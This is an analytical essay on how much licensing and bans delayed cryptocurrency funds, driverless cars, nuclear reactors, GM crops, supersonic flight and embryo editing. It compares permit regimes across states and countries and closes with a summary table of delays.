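In the European Union, fear of Facebook did more to change the law than lobbying by small companies. Facebook announced plans for a global currency called Libra in 2019, and the European Commission proposed a full licensing law the next year. The rules for stablecoins applied from June 2024 and those for exchanges from December 2024. A company licensed in one member state can serve all the others, which removes much of the reason to look for a better jurisdiction outside the EU. Kraken, which had found operating in a single American state too expensive, obtained an Irish licence in June 2025 and now serves France under it (AMF's *Payward Europe Solutions Limited / Kraken Digital Asset Exchange ("Kraken")* (2025)). Tether did not apply for a licence, and the main exchanges stopped offering its token to European customers.

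### Did fewer people use it?

Most figures for the growth of cryptocurrency rise and fall with the price of bitcoin. Hashrate does too, because miners switch off older machines when coins are cheap, as they did in 2026. Stablecoins are a better guide because each is meant to be worth a dollar. Their total value grew from about $5 billion at the start of 2020 to about $250 billion when Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which created the first federal licence for issuing them. The total did fall by about a third between the spring of 2022 and late 2023, after a large stablecoin called TerraUSD collapsed. Much of the demand also comes from people trading other coins. Still, it is hard to find a slowdown in these totals that bans or lawsuits caused.

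Ownership figures are less encouraging for the industry. In the Federal Reserve's yearly survey of American households, the share of adults who had held or used cryptocurrency fell from 12 per cent in 2021 to 10 per cent in 2022 and 7 per cent in 2023, then rose to 8 per cent in 2024. The European Central Bank found that the share of people in the euro area who owned some rose from 4 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2024. These trends do not show that enforcement worked, even though the SEC was suing American exchanges for part of that period while Europe was preparing to license them. The American decline was under way by the autumn of 2022, after prices had crashed and before the SEC sued Coinbase or Binance. The two surveys also ask different questions, and European ownership started from a much lower level.

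Regulation much more clearly delayed one financial product, the bitcoin fund. An American stock exchange needs the SEC's approval to list a new type of fund. In 2013 Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss applied to launch a fund that would hold bitcoin and trade like a share, so that people could invest in bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account. The SEC rejected that application and many later ones, mainly because it thought the bitcoin market was open to manipulation. Canadian regulators allowed such a fund in February 2021. The SEC approved the first American ones in January 2024, after a federal appeals court found its reasons inconsistent. Investors put about $35 billion into them in the first year, net of withdrawals.

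US regulators approved spot bitcoin funds more than ten years after the first application and about three years after the Canadian funds launched. Three years is the fairer measure of the delay, because few brokers or pension managers would have wanted bitcoin in 2013. During those three years, Americans could still buy bitcoin directly from Coinbase in minutes, and some bought the Canadian funds.

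## Have permits or unsolved engineering slowed driverless cars?

Americans waited three years longer than Canadians for a bitcoin fund, and the regulator was plainly the cause, since such a fund takes little engineering. Driverless cars are much harder to build. In the late 2010s several companies promised them within a year or two, and some states permitted driverless cars long before the companies could deploy them.

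### Who permits what

American law regulates vehicles and drivers separately, which fits driverless cars badly because they are both. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study of how regulators cope with new technologies, explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and the states license drivers.

Carmakers certify that their own models meet the standards, without needing NHTSA's approval, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. An ordinary car with added sensors and a computer still meets the standards, so it needs no federal permission. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, and a manufacturer can sell at most 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to raise that cap in stages to 100,000, but the bill died in the Senate. General Motors (GM) asked in February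 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel that it had designed for Cruise, its driverless-car company. NHTSA had not ruled when GM dropped the vehicle in July 2024.

The cap has changed the design of driverless cars more than it has delayed them. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, puts its equipment into cars that keep their steering wheels. The unused wheels waste space and money, but the cap did not apply to any of the 4,488 cars Waymo had in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

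US states decide whether a car may drive with nobody at the wheel. In 2015 Arizona's governor told state agencies to help companies test, and from March 2018 a company could run driverless cars after declaring in writing that the cars could obey traffic law and stop safely if something failed. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars, required no permit and barred cities from adding rules. Texas began to require state authorisation only in 2026.

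California requires much more. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a person at the wheel, testing without one, and "deployment", which means offering the cars to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

### The states as an experiment

If permits were the main obstacle, paid driverless rides should have started first in the states with the fewest requirements, and much later in California.

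| Place | What a company needed | First paid driverless rides for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | A written declaration to the state | October 2020 (Waymo) |
| San Francisco | DMV and CPUC permits | June 2022 (Cruise) |
| Austin | No permit at the time | December 2022 (Cruise) |
| Tampa | No state permit | September 2026 (Waymo) |
| San Diego | DMV and CPUC permits | September 2026 (Waymo) |

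Austin got its first driverless service six months after San Francisco, although Texas had allowed one for more than five years. No company had been ready to launch one, so Texas law cannot have caused the delay.

Phoenix's 20-month lead over San Francisco fits the permit explanation better, but part of that gap comes from the streets. Phoenix has wide, straight roads and dry weather, while San Francisco has hills, fog and crowds. California had let Waymo test without a driver around its Mountain View headquarters from October 2018, two years before the Phoenix launch, but Waymo did not build a public service there.

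The application dates give a tighter estimate of the delay from California's rules. The second permit, which let companies charge for driverless rides, delayed paid rides in San Francisco by seven months for Cruise and eight for Waymo. Cruise gave its first driverless rides in the city, to its own staff, in November 2021. It applied to the CPUC that month and got its permit the following June. In the meantime it could carry the public for free, and it did so from February. Waymo applied in December 2022 and got its permit in August 2023, after San Francisco officials had complained that robotaxis were blocking fire engines.

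By 2026 the permit delay had nearly vanished. In July, Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). The CPUC approved the San Diego service in mid-August (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*), and San Diego opened to the public on the same day as Denver and Tampa (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo may have delayed Denver and Tampa to announce all three together, but it had little reason to delay them for long.

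California's permits have not driven Waymo's business out of the state either. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, 55 per cent of them in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, 34 per cent in Phoenix and 8 per cent in Austin.

China regulates driverless cars more strictly than California does, but paid rides began in both places at about the same time. Chinese cities require companies to test first with a person at the wheel, then with one in the passenger seat, then with nobody, and the city sets the area and hours at each stage. In August 2022, two months after Cruise began charging in San Francisco, the internet company Baidu won the first Chinese permits to charge for rides with no staff in the car. The permits covered parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, with five cars in each city, in daytime only. By late 2025 Baidu was reporting 250,000 driverless rides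 a week. Chinese cities compete to attract the industry, which makes their permits easier to get than they appear from the rules. Still, if permits had determined when paid services began, three such different systems would probably not have produced them within a few months of one another.

### A million trips a day

The companies' forecasts show how much they underestimated the engineering. In 2017 GM said it would have robotaxis in dense cities in 2019. In March 2018 Waymo announced an order for up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, to be built over about two years. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

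Arizona would have allowed nearly all of this, yet in 2020 Waymo had about 300 vehicles around Phoenix. Before the pandemic interrupted the service, they were giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, at most a tenth of them with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. That is about 70,000 a day, or 7 per cent of the 2018 forecast.

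Ford had promised a car without a steering wheel by 2021. In October 2022 it closed Argo AI, the driverless-car company it owned with Volkswagen, and Ford's chief executive said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Ford could have blamed regulators but didn't, so its explanation deserves some weight.

Tesla's service in Texas is a newer test, because Waymo operates there under the same rules. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026. Musk had forecast 500 cars by the end of 2025. In June 2026 Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas and Waymo had 577, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务* (刘 2026), a report in China's National Business Daily. Only about 20 of Tesla's ran without a monitor. Musk said Tesla was waiting for better software before expanding.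 Between July 2025 and April 2026 its Austin cars had 17 known crashes, all with a monitor on board.

Tesla has grown faster since then. It announced on 3 September that its cars had driven a million miles without supervision, up from 380,000 in late July (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Its Houston service still had only 34 cars in October, as counted by Lambert (2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). The Cybercab, a two-seater that Tesla designed without a steering wheel or pedals, may enlarge the fleet. Texas had 1,107 Cybercabs on its register by late November, although riders had spotted only 518 on the road (Hale 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). The registered total is less than half the annual cap on exempted vehicles, so the cap would not yet have limited the fleet even if every Cybercab needed an exemption. It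 could do so in 2027 if Tesla keeps registering them at this rate.

### Uber goes to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without applying for California's testing permit, which cost $150 and which 20 other companies already held. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous under the law because a person was at the wheel. It had taken a similar approach to taxi law. On the first day a bystander's camera recorded one of the cars running a red light.

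A week later the DMV cancelled the registrations of all 16 cars, so Uber could no longer legally drive them. The trial was also too small to have loyal passengers who would defend it. Uber trucked the Volvos to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". By February 2017 they were carrying passengers in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. In March, less than three months after refusing to apply for the California permit, Uber applied and got it.

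On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving Volvos in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a dark road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but it repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had programmed a one-second pause before hard braking to avoid false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The investigators put most of the blame on the driver, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

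There is little evidence that California's permit would have saved Herzberg, because Uber held one when she died. The permit required insurance, trained test drivers and yearly reports of how often a human had to take over, but no proof that the software drove well. The reports might have helped in Arizona, where Uber did most of its driving and had to file none. The New York Times found that Uber's cars there had trouble averaging 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles in California. That gap would have given officials good reason to question Uber.

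Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018 and resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. Two years later it handed the whole programme to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Moving to Arizona had given Uber 15 months of testing and let it avoid a $150 permit.

### What ended Cruise?

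Cruise was Waymo's main rival until the night of 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that stopped before the dragging and did not mention that the dragging had happened. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to show the full video instead of describing the events themselves. A poor internet connection had interrupted it, and nobody had pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public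 and misrepresentation by Cruise.

The suspension applied only in California. Two days later, Cruise also halted its driverless rides in Phoenix, Austin and Houston, where officials had not ordered it to stop. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed nine other executives in December. In 2024 it admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report about the crash. That year it put some cars back on the road in Arizona and Texas, with people at the wheel. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

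The regulator ended Cruise's service in San Francisco, but the loss of trust did more to end the company. Cruise could legally have run empty cars in Texas for the next 14 months but did not. In March 2024, with Cruise still suspended, the CPUC allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles, so California's officials had not turned against robotaxis in general. GM's own explanation points to a third cause, which is that Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year. An owner that already doubted the business would find a scandal a good moment to leave. Without the suspension, though, GM might have kept funding Cruise for some time.

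Losing its permit was a far greater threat to Cruise than a lawsuit. The company reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, a small sum for a business of its size. The permit let the DMV punish a company for hiding what had happened as well as for causing it.

### The freeway bar

Waymo's safety record is much better than Cruise's or Uber's was. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for those not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

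Outside researchers broadly agree. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, and Austin had too few miles for a reliable figure. IIHS had mileage only for Waymo because other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody can say whether their cars are safer than people. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software also changes constantly, so its past record may not show how safe the current cars are.

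If those figures are right, delay leads to injuries that driverless cars would have prevented. Waymo's own numbers imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers have. Suppose California's eight-month wait in 2023 kept five million miles of Waymo rides off the road. That is a high estimate, since Waymo had driven only about seven million driverless miles in total by that October. If those rides would have replaced trips with human drivers, the wait would have led to about fifteen more injury crashes. A delay of the same length in 2026 would cause far more, because the fleet is much bigger.

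The 82 per cent figure does not apply to the latest dispute, however, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. From early April 2026 its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times in California and Arizona, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). On 18 May seven cars entered closed zones in the San Francisco area. *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) traces the failure to software that prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over recognising the closure. Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways the next day and brought the cars back gradually from late July.

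The fix did not work. Between 1 October and 9 November Waymo recorded 11 more incidents in closed lanes. On 5 November three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order changed both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit.

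Waymo then paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company filed a federal recall of its whole fleet on 19 November but was still working on the remedy. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, freeway rides were still paused and there was still no fix. The DMV's bar lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV has set no date for a decision.

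So software is the binding constraint on freeway driving. If the DMV lifted its ban, Waymo's cars would still sometimes drive into roadworks. Had California not acted, the company might have kept driving on freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas, because it had resumed in July with a fix that proved inadequate. But it had stopped nationwide on its own initiative in May, so it probably needed little pressure to stop again.

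A permit let the DMV remove the dangerous part of Waymo's service while its cars kept running on city streets. The federal system works more slowly. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's late-2025 software update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations came after the update, Claims Journal reported.

### Where the law now decides

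In a few places the rules have probably become the main obstacle. New York State requires a licensed driver behind the wheel, even for tests. In August 2025 New York City allowed Waymo to test eight cars with a driver at the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to permit a limited commercial service outside the city, but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers had campaigned against it.

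That requirement had little effect on New Yorkers in 2018, when no company could have given them a driverless ride. It matters more now that Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas, including San Francisco, whose traffic is among the hardest in the country to drive in. Manhattan is denser, and Waymo would need time to learn it, so the law has probably delayed driverless service in New York by a year or two so far.

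Even in New York, the rule has mostly moved the service elsewhere. Waymo has a limited number of cars, and those it cannot use in New York can carry passengers in Denver or Tampa. A ban in one state will reduce total driverless rides only when Waymo can build cars faster than it can put them to use in cities that allow them.

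## Which valuable technologies has regulation held back for decades?

American utilities did not begin building any new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2013, and no airline has been allowed to fly passengers across the United States faster than sound since 1973. New York's driver requirement, by contrast, has delayed driverless rides in the state by a year or two so far.

Drones, ride-hailing, genetic tests, cryptocurrency and driverless cars are misleading examples if taken alone, because they are famous partly for having survived. Uber, Coinbase and Waymo have customers, lobbyists and reporters who follow them, so their fights with regulators are well documented. A reactor that a utility cancelled at the planning stage has none of these. Because of this survivorship bias, someone who studied only famous start-ups would miss the technologies that were held back for forty years, which never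 produced one, and would conclude that regulation causes delays of a few years.

Lists of blocked technologies have the opposite fault. Researchers compile them by looking for technologies that are missing today, many of which would have failed even without regulation. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up over harms that would fall on others. According to its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts has investigated three cases so far: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines, and nuclear power. It values the first two in trillions of dollars. But nobody can sell customers a cooler planet, and a vaccine trial is a way of testing a product. Only nuclear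 power had an industry that was already selling it on a large scale.

### American reactors

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear reactors, forecast that they would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. They supplied about a fifth that year. By the end of 2003 utilities had ordered 259 reactors and cancelled 124 of them, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

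The reactors that utilities did finish became extremely expensive. Engineers compare reactors by overnight cost, which excludes interest on loans, as if the reactor were built in a single night. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiled this figure reactor by reactor. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) uses that data to show American costs rising from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000, in 2010 dollars, for some reactors finished after 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

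Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, tightened its safety rules until new plants cost too much to build. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. New requirements often applied to half-built plants, so contractors sometimes tore out finished work.

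The paperwork also slowed ordinary jobs. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes an account of the Diablo Canyon plant in California. If one component got in the way of another, the crew had to record the clash, send it to an engineer, and work on something else for days or weeks until a drawing and an approval came back. This happened thousands of times. The paper also cites a 1980 study that blamed regulation for a 176 per cent rise in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

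### Dividing the blame

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) used federal cost records for one standard Westinghouse design. They found that 72 per cent of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. This shows what the extra money was spent on, but not why utilities had to spend it.

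To find out why, they modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety inspections and procedures that interfered with the work, and about 30 per cent to research and development, mainly a redesign that needed a much thicker steel shell. The remaining 40 per cent or so came from crews getting slower for other reasons, such as missing tools and low morale.

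The Institute for Progress applies the first 30 per cent to the cost of whole plants, but the figure covers only the containment building, whose direct costs were 3 to 4 per cent of the total. It probably understates regulation's effect on that building's cost, because the redesign was partly meant to improve safety and the federal records attribute poor morale to constant rule changes and inspections. But a 1980 survey found that workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, which looks more like bad management. Nobody has a good figure for regulation's share of the cost of a whole plant.

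### Slower demand and dearer money

Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman doubt that safety rules were the main problem. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause …?* (2011), they point out that electricity demand grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to about 3 per cent. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that earns nothing for ten years. Some builders had also started work with only a tenth of the design complete. A 1978 law opened the industry to independent power producers, whose investors had to bear the cost overruns that utilities had passed on to customers.

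Their best evidence is that about 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations came before 1979, and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

These dates rule out the accident as the cause, but not regulation, because the rules had been multiplying since 1971. Interest rates cannot explain the rise in overnight cost either, since that measure excludes interest. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, reasonably criticise Lovering and colleagues for using it, because it hardly reflects the cost of a long delay. Slow demand could still have raised overnight costs indirectly, because a utility that did not yet need the power had reason to slow the work, and then paid its engineers and supervisors for more years.

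Demand therefore probably explains most of why orders stopped in the mid-1970s. Regulation does more to explain why the reactors already under way became so expensive and why few companies wanted to order reactors again later.

### Reactors in other countries

Every country with a serious nuclear industry licenses its reactors, but construction costs have risen in some and fallen in others. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have been roughly stable since. Chinese builders finish a reactor in five to six years, about half the American time.

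The researchers credit cheap state finance, standard designs, stable rules and Chinese-made parts, some of which cost half as much as imports. China adopted more advanced safety features after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, without an American-style rise in costs. South Korea froze one design and built it repeatedly, and its overnight costs fell by about half between reactors begun in 1972 and in 1997. The South Korean figures come from the utility without an independent audit, and exchange rates make any comparison between countries rough, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain all of it. Requiring permission did not make reactors unaffordable, and much of the rise in American costs probably came from changing the conditions after construction had started, in an industry that was building dozens of different designs.

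Germany is a simpler case, because neither construction costs nor weak demand can explain why its government closed working reactors. It decided to close them after Fukushima and shut the last ones in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of the reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 deaths a year from dirtier air, as coal plants replaced some of the lost power.

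### What the United States lost

Heninger estimates that the country would save $16 billion a year if new nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of its electricity, assuming different rules made the plants far cheaper to build. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money. He estimates that the reactors would save about 2,000 lives a year if they replaced gas and 20,000 if they replaced coal. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) gives a much higher figure of 2.3 million avoidable early deaths. It starts from an old goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, which utilities with too much capacity were already abandoning before the Three Mile Island accident.

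The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues permits quickly. In 2026 it approved a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a 14-month review. In November it approved four reactors at a Texas site owned by the chemical company Dow, the first permit for a gas-cooled design of this kind in nearly 60 years. Dow immediately said that the permit was not a final decision to build. Costs are still high, so the permit is no longer the main obstacle there.

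The old rules may still be adding to those costs, because relaxing a rule does not bring back experienced workers. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, compared with a first estimate of $14 billion. The Department of Energy traced the overrun partly to unfinished engineering and partly to a workforce that had no experience because the country had hardly built a reactor for thirty years.

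### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American farmers have grown genetically modified (GM) crops since 1996, and more than 90 per cent of their maize and soya is now modified. The European Union requires approval for each GM crop before planting, and its member states have mostly refused to give it. In 1998 the EU approved a maize called MON810 that makes its own insecticide. It has since approved only one more crop for planting, a potato from the German company BASF, which waited more than 13 years for the permit and withdrew the potato two years later. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban even approved crops, and more than half have done so.

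Farmers wanted GM maize in some parts of Europe more than others. In Spain, where the insect that MON810 kills is a serious pest, farmers planted it on about a third of the country's maize land at its peak in 2013. Shoppers were a bigger obstacle. Two British supermarkets sold a cheap, clearly labelled GM tomato purée from 1996, and it sold well until public alarm led them to drop it in 1999. Without the approval rules, Europe would probably have grown a lot of GM maize for animals and little GM food for people. European livestock already eat GM crops, because the EU imports millions of tonnes of GM soya every year. Regulation kept the crop out of European fields for more than 25 years but barely slowed the technology elsewhere.

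The EU is now loosening its rules for plants made with new genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the GM law covered such plants. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on its terms in December 2025. Under that agreement, edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced are exempt from most of the GM rules. The rules still apply to plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or make insecticide, the two traits that made GM crops a commercial success in America.

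### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a pressure wave that people below hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the FAA set off 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test whether the public would tolerate them. About a quarter of residents told interviewers they could never learn to live with them. In 1973 the agency banned civil supersonic flight over land.

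The ban closed the world's largest domestic air market to supersonic flight, but it is hard to show that supersonic airliners would have been a good business there. Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's in 1971. Concorde, built by Britain and France, could still fly supersonically over the ocean, but only 14 ever entered airline service. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on it in January 1973, two months before the ban. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and the price of oil quadrupled the following winter. The Soviet Union could fly its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, over its own territory, but ended passenger service after 55 flights, largely because the aircraft was unreliable.

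The ban may have done more harm later, by discouraging work on quieter aircraft. It limited speed instead of noise, so a company that softened the boom still could not have flown faster than sound over land. In January 2025 the American start-up Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. In June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to regulate noise instead. NASA's X-59, designed to reduce the boom to a thump, first flew that October.

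Boom's airliner still needs an engine and a great deal of money. In December 2025 the company said it would sell gas turbines derived from that engine to data centres and put the proceeds into the aircraft. United Airlines has agreed to buy 15 if they meet its requirements, so there is some demand. But fuel and development costs would probably have kept supersonic travel small even without regulation.

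### Editing human embryos

Changes to an embryo's DNA pass to the resulting person's descendants, so most countries with a law on the subject forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since late 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to do this.

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. He left prison in 2022.

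He Jiankui did not have a product that the law was keeping from the public. His edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and at least one twin seems to have had a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Medical demand is also small, because couples who carry a serious inherited disease can usually have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Demand for taller or cleverer children might be much greater, but those traits depend on thousands of genes, and nobody knows how to edit them safely.

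Research may be different, since laboratories have little reason to perfect a treatment that nobody is allowed to use. Some investors disagree. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco company with $30 million, had been looking at places where embryo editing is legal, such as the United Arab Emirates.

### Do crushed industries reappear elsewhere?

Preventive's search would test a general argument that Heninger makes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He observes that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. Such a centre is difficult to build because it needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and a prospect of profit in the same place. If regulation destroys one, he argues, it typically does not move to another country, and countries that ignore international norms rarely attract the best researchers.

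Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, because the designs exist and their value is known. So Heninger expects rules to be better at preventing a technology from appearing than at stopping its spread. He notes that countries building reactors today still use types from before 1970. A Chinese reactor that began producing power in 2021 is based on a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988, and China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows an American one from the 1960s. He does not claim that bans usually work, and he thinks the successful ones took a concerted effort. Most of his examples have lasted about 50 years.

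Nuclear power partly supports this, since invention stalled but construction moved abroad. China generated 488 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in 2025, 62 per cent of the American total, and it could overtake the United States before 2030. The designs are also old partly because a utility buying a plant to run for sixty years prefers a type with a long record.

GM crops count against the argument. Europe had a strong centre in Ghent, Belgium, where scientists were among the first to put new genes into plants. When the EU stopped approving crops, much of the commercial work moved across the Atlantic, and in 2012 BASF moved its plant-science headquarters to North Carolina. BASF could do this because the United States already had companies, laboratories and farmers who wanted the seeds. Supersonic flight is weak evidence either way, since the British, French and Soviet programmes ended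 mainly for commercial and technical reasons.

Heninger's argument therefore seems to hold best where there is no second centre when the first one closes. The argument is about invention, so Bitcoin miners who shipped their machines out of China do not refute it.

### Maas's catalogue of restraint

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers a wider range of technologies. An early product of a continuing project, it lists more than twenty cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that looked promising. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, French hovertrains, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. In another case, investors in England did not invest in mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament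 had banned them.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember failures of arms control and forget machines that were never built. Observers who do come across an unbuilt machine tend to assume it would never have worked, and he thinks they are sometimes wrong.

That is a fair warning about the five modern cases, but his catalogue gives little evidence of how often a regulator can stop a product that people want to buy. Most of his examples are weapons or state projects, whose only customer was the government that cancelled them. By his own account, some governments stopped because of cost, infighting or doubts that the technology would work. The closest case to a regulated consumer product is firearms in Japan, which the Tokugawa shoguns restricted for 250 years while the country was largely closed to foreign trade. He also doesn't compare his cases with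 technologies that governments tried and failed to restrain, so we can't calculate a success rate from them.

His account of what made restraint easier is more useful. It helped if a technology took a long time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, if a single institution controlled it, or if the public disliked it. He finds these features weaker or absent in AI. Reactors and supersonic airliners take a long time to develop and need billions of dollars before they earn anything, while embryo editing and GM food face public dislike. Uber had none of these features and could sell its first ride within months of starting.

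## When do permitting regimes hold, and when do they erode?

Ten technologies met the sixteen bans and permitting regimes below, and the delays ran from almost nothing to half a century.

| Technology and place | Permission required | Delay and its reach | Main way around | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular telephones, US | Federal radio licence | Four to five years, perhaps seven; whole country | None | Service from 1983 |
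| Drones within sight, US | FAA exemption | Two to three years; paid flights only | Flying illegally | General rule in 2016 |
| Drones out of sight, US | FAA waiver or carrier certificate | About three avoidable years; worst for small firms | Tests abroad, then exemptions | General rule still under review |
| Ride-hailing, US | Taxi licences | Little for passengers; a year in Austin | Ignoring cities, lobbying states | Legal in 49 states by 2019 |
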